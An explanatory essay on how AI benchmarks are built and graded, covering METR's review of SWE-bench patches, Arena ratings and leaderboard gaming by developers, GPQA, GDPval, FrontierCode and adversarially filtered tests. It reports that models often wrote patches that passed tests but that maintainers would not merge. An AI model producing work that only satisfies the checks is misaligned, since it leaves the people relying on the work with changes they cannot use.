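Users can catch a wrong answer more easily when it admits doubt. According to an AI judge, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures it examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second judge found a smaller gap (26%, 10% and 6%). Neither judge labelled correct answers in this way, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often whether or not they are right.

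Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest of these models on Epoch AI's capabilities index but ranks ninth on family pass^4. Refusals account for only about 2.5 points of its shortfall. Most of the rest comes from wrong answers, particularly on questions with pictures, so a user who works with photographs or charts could reasonably prefer a model with a lower index score.

### Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

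In a study of SWE-bench Verified, METR found that maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

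Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted all of these, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of the tasks and wrote acceptable patches for about 23%, or a third after the adjustment.

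The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. METR had only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and its error bars don't account for this uncertainty. At 54%, the gap would still be about 16 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, but in a small check it found that the tests rejected correct work in one of 27 tasks.

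The reviews also showed changes that the test scores did not. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, more patches passed the tests, but the number good enough to merge barely rose, because many of the newly passing patches had code quality problems, such as being needlessly long or ignoring the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, which hardly affects test scores but saves reviewers work. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of Anthropic's models. These comparisons use 50 to 63 passing patches per model, so only the larger differences are reliable.

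METR does not interpret the results as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The reviewers' conditions were also unusual, since they had no automatic checks to run and may have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap could be quite different for current frontier models.

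### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, measures which answers people prefer. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes made before the reveal count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each language model a strength *β* and assumes that A beats B with probability

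*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*β*_A − *β*_B)))

This is the S-curve from item response theory, with an opponent in place of a test item. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that on the usual published scale, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. Reliably detecting a 10-point lead would take about 9,500 direct votes between the two models, even without ties.

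The rating shows only which of two models' answers people tend to prefer, so two poor models can be as far apart as two excellent ones. It also gives each model a single strength score, which can't represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A). *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that this single-score assumption fails when models are similar. However, formulas that allow circular preferences predict new votes almost no better, so circular preferences don't seem to be the main problem.

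Visitors are reasonably good judges. In the original *Chatbot Arena* (2024) paper, they agreed with experts on 73% to 83% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. A model that writes convincingly but gets facts wrong can therefore do somewhat better on Arena than it would if experts were judging.

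### Length and formatting

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang of the Arena team asked why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Arena and Claude so low, "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". They suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers.

To separate style from the rest, they added a term to the formula:

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γz*)))

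To get *z* for length, the team divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, then puts the result on a common scale with the other style features. Before scaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The team estimates *γ*, the effect of length on votes, together with the models' strengths. The calculation also includes terms for headers, lists and bold text.

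Length had by far the largest effect. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later LMArena analysis with more features, reported a coefficient of 0.238 for length, about eight times the 0.029 for headers, and found that a positive tone helped slightly. With length and formatting controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell below most frontier models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place on hard prompts. In this case, users' informal impressions matched the corrected ranking better than the raw one.

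The correction can also remove real differences in quality. A longer answer may be better because it includes a step that the reader needs, but the formula counts part of that advantage as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials. Researchers could ask the same model for short and long versions of an answer, check that both had the same content, and use votes between them to measure the effect of length alone. A customer may also find clear formatting worth paying for. The raw rating is then the better guide, if the customer's taste resembles that of Arena's visitors.

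### Private testing before release

Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 such models on the site in the period before it released Llama 4. Arena published scores only for models that developers later released, so a developer could test many versions and pick the one that scored best.

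The best score among several submissions is partly luck, as is the best of several benchmark runs. If 27 identical models each had a standard error of 10 points, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The gap is about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary chance variation, but a developer could exploit it by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

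Arena replied that any developer may test as many models as it has capacity for, and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. It estimated that a developer who tests 50 models with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points from luck. That is plausible, because a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the top score among 50 equally good models would be about 14 points too high by chance. This advantage disappears as people vote on the released model. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes.

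Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they put the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers chose themselves. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for the size of the effect on the real site.

Developers can also gain an advantage that fresh votes don't remove. If the versions really differ, a developer can choose the one that best suits Arena's visitors, which may not be the one that does the most useful work. Arena considers this a benefit, since the site is meant to help developers find their best model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address the practice of picking the best of many private scores. He argued that this gives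 companies a strong incentive to game the ranking and hides useful information about the versions that did worse. The released model may also differ from the one people voted on. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on Arena turned out not to be the one Meta had made public.

Developers also receive the prompts that people send to their models. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Arena, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. This suggests that a model can learn to do well on the kind of prompts Arena's visitors write without improving much elsewhere. Arena points out that an AI judge grades Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on human votes.

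Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies. The criticism matters most for small gaps at the top, because selection could account for all of a 10-point lead, but a 100-point lead is far too large for luck alone to explain.

### Do impressions survive when the names are hidden?

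Users often complain that a model has become worse since its release. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, checked whether people judge an unchanged model more harshly over time. They used 1.26 million blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on fixed model versions.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among returning voters, tracked by identifiers based on network addresses, whose votes spanned at least a month. The rise remained after controls for language, content and difficulty, so harder prompts don't seem to be the reason. Most likely, better models had raised people's expectations.

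Preferences between models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A user's impression that a model has declined over several months is therefore weak evidence that it has, and a preference between two models on the same prompt is more trustworthy. But companies sometimes change a model without changing its name, as Chen and colleagues note, so some complaints are justified.

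These voters never knew which models they were judging, so their votes can't show how much a name influences people. Arena also has a mode in which visitors choose two named models and vote between them, but it leaves these votes out of the rankings. Comparing named and blind votes on the same pairs of models would test the influence of names fairly directly. The prompts would have to be similar in both modes, because people who choose a specific model may have a specific task in mind.

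People can still disagree about answers when the models' names are hidden. Itzhak and colleagues had language models judge the same answers to programming problems from two standard benchmarks from the point of view of four imagined users, each with different criteria. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, in 3% of comparisons for the beginner and 91% for the advanced programmer.

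When the problems were then rewritten to suit each user, GPT-5.1's win rate rose to 77% for the beginner and fell to 58% for the advanced programmer. Rewording the problems without tailoring them to the user left the rates near their original values, at 6% for the beginner and 93% for the advanced programmer. Both the choice of task and the standard for a good answer can therefore reverse a preference. No real beginners or experts took part, so the experiment shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are among people.

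### Eight models that graders could not separate

Some of the differences people perceive may be very small. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated ten AI products on 62 open questions, from mathematics and coding to safety and professional knowledge. They compared each answer with an expert-written reference answer and scored how faithfully it matched on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers converted the scores into a deviation, (5 − score)/4, so 0% is a perfect match and 100% is the worst possible.

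Eight of the ten products, including ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama, had deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%. For all 28 pairs among the eight, the study ruled out a true difference of 5 points or more. Someone who finds one of these products clearly better than another may be reacting to its tone, its interface or a few memorable answers.

The other two did much better, with deviations of 47.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 49.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The study's results therefore support treating eight models as nearly equal and about 30 points behind these two. Claude and Gemini were 2.4 points apart overall but had different strengths. On professional knowledge, Claude's deviation was 45.9% and Gemini's was 82.7%, while Gemini did better on reasoning.

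The tie among the eight may not reveal much about their quality. A deviation of 80% corresponds to an average mark of 1.8, between "completely unfaithful" and "mostly unfaithful". ChatGPT had a deviation of 79.6% even in mathematics, where a right answer should usually match the reference. Either the products gave very poor answers, or the raters marked down good answers that differed from the reference. Marks that are mostly 1 or 2 also leave little room to show differences between products, as do scores near the maximum on a saturated test. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer can score badly if its structure or emphasis differs from the reference, and that their method may have produced the cluster.

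The blinding was also imperfect. Each participant typed the questions into all ten products and collected the answers before rating them with the names removed, so some may have remembered an answer or recognised a product's style. This could have affected the gap between the leading pair and the rest, but it is unlikely to have made the other eight products equal.

In the same study, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both ran GPT-5.2, so comparing them is a small test of whether the product around a model matters. Their deviations were almost the same, at 80.4% and 79.9%. This is evidence against a large effect from the product, but both results were in the part of the scale where scores were crowded together, so a difference would be hard to see. Hidden instructions and other features could still account for part of the 30-point gap, because participants used every model through its public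 website with default settings. Repeating the study with direct access to the models, the same instructions for each and several reference answers per question would show how much of the gap remains.

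## How do experts write and grade harder tests?

Aledhari and colleagues' results were hard to interpret because they relied on single reference answers. Every expert-written test needs sound items and sound grading. Specialists wrote difficult exam questions for GPQA, and professionals provided samples of their work for OpenAI's GDPval. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, draws on judgments from the people who run software projects about which changes they would accept.

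### GPQA: questions that a web search can't answer

Specialists wrote the questions for GPQA, which appeared in November 2023, and two groups then tried to answer them. Other specialists in the same field checked whether an expert could reach the answer in the key. Skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web for more than half an hour, checked whether an outsider could look it up. Their searches also provided a rough check on originality, since a question copied from an accessible web page should be easy to answer from that page.

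The specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly and the outsiders 34%, according to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*. If we correct for guessing with the formula from MMLU, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders, even with web access, knew about 12%.

When a physicist misses a physics question, the question may be very hard, the answer key may be wrong, or the physicist may have made a careless mistake. Steel.dev gives the specialists' accuracy as 74% after discounting identified mistakes. Those mistakes therefore explain about 9 of the 35 percentage points the specialists lost, and the cause of the other 26 is unclear.

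The Diamond subset handles disagreement by keeping only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders missed. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* calls these the most challenging questions in GPQA. They are the hardest for outsiders, but the rule tends to remove questions that an expert got wrong, including some that were hard but sound. The same page lists the 65% and 34% figures next to Diamond, although they come from the larger set. Experts should score above 65% on questions chosen because experts got them right, so a model that scores 70% on Diamond has not necessarily outperformed them.

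Current models have gone well past that level. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* no longer covers new ones, because the test is saturated.

### GDPval: work that professionals would hand to a client

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) commissioned work products instead of questions. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the occupations that have the highest total earnings and consist mainly of computer work. This gave them 44 occupations, from lawyers to nurses.

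Recruits needed at least four years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. They had 14 years' experience on average, and fewer than one applicant in ten contributed to the full set of 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a technical drawing. A general reviewer first checked that the task met the project's rules. A second reviewer, from the author's occupation, then confirmed that a colleague could complete it from the material provided, and a third worked with the author until the task was good enough. OpenAI's models also flagged possible problems, but the experts decided what to change.

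For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation compared unlabelled work, some by people and some by models. A model's headline score is the share of comparisons in which its work was judged at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models at release, with 47.6%. The test can keep separating models as they improve, because OpenAI can replace the human work with better work once models usually win.

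The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Layout also affected the grades a good deal. Claude excelled at layout and GPT-5 at accuracy. Layout is fair to measure because clients care about it too, but it depends partly on the prompt. Telling GPT-5 to check its formatting raised its win rate by 5 points.

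A win rate also counts every loss equally, however bad the work was. When other experts re-rated GPT-5's losing work, they preferred it to the human's in about 23% of ratings. In about another 29%, they judged it bad or worse, including about 3% where they called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In most of the rest, they found it usable but weaker.

### FrontierCode 2.0: would the maintainer merge it?

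FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 private tasks in real software projects. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). The grading largely follows the first version's, which Lu, Pan and colleagues explain in detail in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026).

The maintainer writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good patch, and marks each criterion as blocking or non-blocking. Some criteria are ordinary tests of what the code does. Others run the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the problem. Some limit which files a patch may change, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

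One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning message in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of each long message and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The program prints the same text either way. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, the remaining lines will still go to the error stream. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so the patch scores zero. A human contributor would more likely get a comment asking for a small correction.

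Each author also has to test the rubric, first by trying to pass with a wrong or lazy solution, then by writing a correct solution that looks nothing like the reference and checking that it passes. Four more solutions of different quality show whether the scores spread out sensibly. Finally, an experienced colleague and a Cognition researcher review the task.

The zero rule magnifies small differences between models. Suppose one model meets each blocking criterion with a probability of 95% and another with 97%, independently of the other criteria. With ten criteria, they pass 60% and 74% of tasks. With fourteen, they pass 49% and 65%, so a 2-point gap on each criterion becomes a gap of more than 16 points on whole tasks. Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria than the first version, about the same increase as from ten to fourteen. Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If each criterion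 wrongly rejects good work 1% of the time, fourteen together reject 13% of good patches.

FrontierCode also leaves some requirements unstated on purpose. If a prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the model should fix both. In SWE-bench, auditors treated unstated requirements as faults. The difference is whether a competent programmer could infer the requirement from the request and the existing code, as with a second copy of a bug but not an arbitrary function name. To check whether the requirements could be inferred, Cognition's researchers solved a random sample of tasks from the first version themselves.

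In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviewers found cases that the original missed. The standard may therefore be higher than the one the projects applied. Grading the original changes with the same rubrics would show how many human contributions meet the higher standard.

### How well do graders agree?

GDPval is the one of the three tests with detailed figures on agreement between graders. Patwardhan and colleagues count a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For verdicts *A* and *B* on the same piece of work, agreement is the average of

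1 − |*A* − *B*|

Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time by this measure. An automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, which the paper describes as only 5% below the human level. But two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so the experts beat chance by 20.8 points and the automatic grader beat it by 15.7, about three-quarters as much.

Agreement also looks better when one side nearly always wins. If experts prefer the human's work nine times in ten, a grader that always chooses the human will agree with them 90% of the time without reading anything. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. Average agreement across many models is therefore a poor guide to how well a grader can compare the best ones.

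Disagreement between experts shrinks the gaps between models. Suppose that one of two pieces of work really is better, that each expert recognises it with probability *q*, and that there are no ties. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Setting this equal to 0.708 gives a *q* of about 0.82. If a model's work is truly better in a share *W* of comparisons, its expected win rate is

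*qW* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *W*) = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*W*

With *q* at 0.82, a true lead of 10 points over another model shows up as about 6.5 points. More comparisons make that figure more precise but don't correct the understatement. If the experts disagree because their tastes differ, there is no true answer, and the win rate estimates how often a professional would prefer the model's work, which may be more useful to a buyer.

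| Grading method | Example | Evidence of accuracy | Main weakness | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | GPQA | Depends on the key | Guessing and wrong keys | Almost none per answer |
| Expert comparison | GDPval | Two experts agree 70.8% of the time | Differences in taste; recognisable styles | 109 minutes, or $86 at median wages, for a grader's first look at a task |
| Model comparison | GDPval's automatic grader | Agrees with experts 65.7% of the time | May favour related models | None per answer, but 12 of the 220 tasks were unsuitable |
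| Rubric with tests and a model judge | FrontierCode | 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, by Cognition's count | One wrong blocking verdict gives zero | Over 40 hours to build a task, little per answer |

The automatic grader agreed less well with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own answers. That is plausible, but low agreement doesn't show whether the grader rated this work too high or too low. Comparing the win rates that experts and the grader gave each model would show the direction of the errors.

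The 81% in the last row should also be read with caution, because Lu and colleagues at Cognition apply it in one place to wrongly accepted patches and in another to both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected ones. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in the results of such tests.

### Why long tasks make small tests

If a team has *B* hours to spend and each item takes *h* hours to make, it can afford *B*/*h* items. The standard error of a score *s* is then

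√(*s*(1 − *s*)*h*/*B*)

so it grows with the square root of *h*. Items that take 100 times as long to make give error bars ten times as wide for the same budget.

FrontierCode's 132 tasks took 40 hours each, for a total of at least 5,280 hours, or two and a half working years. The best model scored about 45% at launch, and the standard error for a score near that could be as large as 4.3 points. Reducing it to 1 point could take nearly 2,500 tasks and almost 50 working years.

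Experts have to grade each new model separately. For GDPval, each model attempted 220 tasks three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about a working year of professional time. Even so, GDPval has only five tasks for each occupation, too few to show which model is better at accounting, for example.

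Artificial Analysis runs its 3,000-question knowledge test once, FrontierCode 2.0 three times, and a set of 40 physics problems five times. Repeating a test reduces only the prediction noise.

### Hard for experts, but useful for what?

A question can be hard because it is obscure, ambiguous or wrong. Having experts write the questions makes these flaws less likely but doesn't rule them out. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath's first four tiers, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, although the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

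Even sound academic questions are a weak guide to which frontier model will be more useful at work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tie on GPQA Diamond but not on office automation. A GPQA question states everything that matters and lists the possible answers, while much of a real job is finding out what the client wants and where the information is.

GDPval comes closer to this but also leaves much of it out. Its graders called 89% of the requests well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes work that depends on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or conversations with colleagues.

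Someone also has to check the model's work. GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks 90 times faster than the professionals, who needed 404 minutes on average. But if a professional spends 109 minutes reviewing each result and redoes the 61% that aren't good enough, a task takes about 360 minutes on average, which is 1.12 times faster than without the model. Making the model's work slightly better may therefore save more time than making the model much faster.

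OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) tests more directly whether GDPval predicts use. It compares how much GPT-5.6 had improved on the GDPval tasks relevant to each business department with how fast that department's use of frontier models grew. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), so differences in benchmark gains would account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With so few departments, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, which means the data are also compatible with no relationship. People may also use a model more because a manager encourages it or because it has become easier to access.

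### Does the choice of fields decide the winner?

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to pick occupations by their place in the US economy, as GDPval does. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where better models quickly pay for themselves, so they think a test of frontier models should cover those fields. Their benchmark, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, includes chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. They also consider GDPval out of date because OpenAI designed it before agents were in wide use.

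The argument makes sense for an investor or an AI company, but it rests on a revenue forecast, and an insurer choosing a model would learn more from insurance tasks. Leaving out government may also make the test harder, since government was one of the sectors where the best models had nearly matched professionals on GDPval in 2025.

SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* lists 206 tasks in 11 fields, made with 14 specialist data companies. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0%, and the seventh-ranked model scored 8.2%. If each task is pass or fail and counts equally, those two scores are only about 1.3 standard errors apart. Each field has about 19 tasks on average, so a score of 20% in one field has a standard error of about 9 points. Nearly every model scored zero on finance and law, so those fields barely separated the models.

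Different models still led in different fields. Opus 5.5 came first in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and AI research, and Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and software engineering. Meta's Muse Wonder Full led in cybersecurity, where safety filters stop some of the other models from attempting the tasks. Some of these leads may be due to chance, but if they are real, any of the four models could rank first overall, depending on how the fields are weighted.

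Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) accept part of this point in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They published a second ranking that gives partial credit in finance and law and leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where safety filters intervene. They think either ranking could be defended as the correct one. The choice depends on whether refusals should count as failures, as it does with Fable 5's two scores on GPQA Diamond.

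They are less even-handed about impressions. At launch they were pleased that the ranking matched their own view of the models. They later responded to social media users' praise for Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked sixth, by saying that most of these users don't work on hard enough problems and are judging how pleasant a model is to use. That may be true, but then their own impressions are weak support for the ranking too. A better check would be to have specialists use the models on new projects, without knowing which model they are using, and see whether the results match the GDPx ranking.

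The larger gaps are less likely to be due to luck. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9%. Under the same pass-or-fail assumption, Astra's lead over Fable is less than one standard error, and its lead over Carbon is about 2.4 standard errors.

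## Is a test built from questions that models fail fair to every model?

Experts can't be sure which of their questions will be hard for a current model, so many test makers try each question on one or more models and keep it only if a model gets it wrong. Researchers call these questions adversarial items. Selecting items this way leaves plenty of room for higher scores on a new test, but it can also penalise the models used for screening and select questions with wrong answer keys.

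### Three ways to find failures

For Adversarial NLI, a test from 2020, writers tried to fool a model that answered as they worked. A writer received a short passage and added a statement that the passage supported, contradicted or left open. The model guessed which of the three it was, and if it guessed wrong, other people checked the writer's label. The researchers then trained a stronger model on data that included the new items, and the writers tried to fool that one. There were three rounds in all. Dynabench, a website, extended the method to other tasks, such as answering questions about a text and recognising hate speech. Writers who see a model's answers learn its weak spots and return to them, so the items may reflect that model's weaknesses more than difficulty in general.

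HellaSwag (2019) used automatic filtering. Each item gives the start of a scene and four possible endings, one real and three written by a program. A second program learned to tell real endings from generated ones. Whenever it spotted a false ending too easily, the researchers swapped in another. People answered over 95% of the finished items correctly, while the best models of the time answered under 50%. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 95.3%, which left almost no room for better models to score higher.

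SimpleBench (2024) is a set of trick questions that people find easy. One looks like an arithmetic problem about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, but the answer is zero because the ice melts. People in a small trial averaged 83.7%, and the best model at launch, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. Current models usually do well on simple questions chosen to make them fail, as Kelly and colleagues found with Humanity's First Exam.

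### How screening breaks a tie

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 items correctly, and 45 of those items are ones they both solve. Each model solves 15 items that the other misses, and both miss 25. A test maker who uses A to screen the items throws out the 60 that A solved. On the remaining 40, A scores 0% and B scores 37.5%, although the two models were tied on the full set.

| Items kept | Number | A's score | B's score |
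|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Items A missed | 40 | 0% | 37.5% |
| Items B missed | 40 | 37.5% | 0% |
| Items both missed | 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Items at least one missed | 55 | 27.3% | 27.3% |

Screening the questions with both models treats them alike, but neither can answer any of the 25 remaining questions correctly, so the test can no longer rank one above the other. It can still rank other models.

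Models that took no part in the screening can also lose out if they resemble the model that did. If A solves a share *a* of all items, another model solves a share *x*, and their results have a correlation of *r*, the other model's score on the items A missed is

*x* − *r*√(*x*(1 − *x*)*a*/(1 − *a*))

A model whose errors are unrelated to A's scores the same on the filtered items as on the full set. In the example, *r* is 0.375, and B drops from 60% to 37.5%. Chen found average correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. At those values, a model that solves 60% of all items would score 28% or 32% on the filtered ones. A model from the screening model's family would therefore score about 4 points lower than an equally good model from another family. That difference is small compared with A's own drop, but larger than many of the gaps between frontier models.

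The last row of the table shows a gentler rule, which drops an item only if every screening model solves it. Artificial Analysis (2026) used a version of this rule when it updated its Intelligence Index in October. The index leaves out 30 of the 70 research-level physics problems in CritPt v2 because seven frontier models solved them in all five attempts. On the other 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models also solved the 30 easy problems, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. Astra is the equivalent of 4.4 problems ahead either way. Dropping the easy problems makes the gap look larger and the test cheaper to run, but adds no evidence about which model is better.

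Even this rule can favour models that weren't used to select the questions. Suppose a third model, C, also solves 60 of the original 100 items, but only 40 of the 45 that A and B both solve. The rule removes those 45, including five that C missed. C solves 20 of the remaining 55, or 36%, while A and B each solve 15, or 27%.

### Do real tests show this bias?

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered test sets with each of 18 screening models. They adapted AFLite, a method that trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the test items and removes the items that the classifiers usually get right. Models scored lower on test sets filtered with stronger screening models.

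They also ran smaller experiments on Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, a reading test whose questions people wrote to fool live models. Again, stronger screening models lowered every model's score, but the screening model's own score fell disproportionately. This matches the worked example and is good evidence that such tests can misrank the model they were built against. It is weaker evidence about how the other models rank, and the experiments used language models from 2021 or earlier.

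The bias should fade as models improve. Suppose two new models both solve all 60 items that A solved. Of the 40 that A missed, the first solves 30 and the second solves 25. They score 90% and 85% on the full set, and 75% and 62.5% on the items A missed. The order is the same, and the lead is five items in both cases. A test screened by much weaker models should therefore barely bias a comparison of today's best ones. The bias matters most in the first months, when people use the test to compare the screening models with their direct competitors.

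### How Humanity's Last Exam came about

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam by screening questions and having experts review them. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also be an author of the paper. Contributors were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

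Each question first went to several leading models. A short-answer question passed if they all failed, and a multiple-choice question if they did worse on average than random guessing. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the question's writer to change it, for example by adding options. The method therefore involved both screening questions and revising them in response to the models' answers.

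| Stage | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get a question past the models | 70,000 |
| Questions that the models failed | 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 |
| Public questions at first release | 2,700 |
| Public questions in the final version | 2,500 |

The number of candidate questions comes from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper that the organisers and contributors published in *Nature*. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each surviving question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it. Organisers and trained experts then chose the final questions and kept some private to check later whether models had overfitted to the public ones.

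After the release, the organisers paid people to report errors. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, checked those by hand and removed the ones that were easy to look up. Some replacements came from a backup pool. Phan and colleagues finalised the public set at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

The models of the time scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly due to the test's design. Scores were above zero because a model's answers vary, so one that failed a question during screening might get it right later. The organisers chose not to filter out these questions too, which was fairer because another round would have removed more questions that the screening models could answer. Phan and colleagues also warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, so GPT-4o's 2.7% and Claude 3.5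 Sonnet's 4.1% are a poor basis for ranking those two models.

Because of the screening, the exam's launch results also exaggerate how overconfident the models were on questions in general. Each model had to state how sure it was of its answer, and Phan and colleagues found that models were often very confident when they were wrong. But suppose a model says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 90 right, which is perfect calibration. If a test maker keeps only the ten questions it missed, the same model appears to be 90% sure and always wrong.

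### Why the filter collects wrong answer keys

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, and 5% have a wrong answer in the key. A model correctly answers 90% of the 950 sound questions and misses the other 95. It is also marked wrong on the 50 faulty questions, assuming it never gives the wrong answer listed in the key. The test maker keeps only the 145 questions marked wrong, and 50 of them, or about 34%, have a wrong key.

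In general, if a share *e* of the drafts has a wrong key and the model solves a share *a* of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is

*e*/(*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

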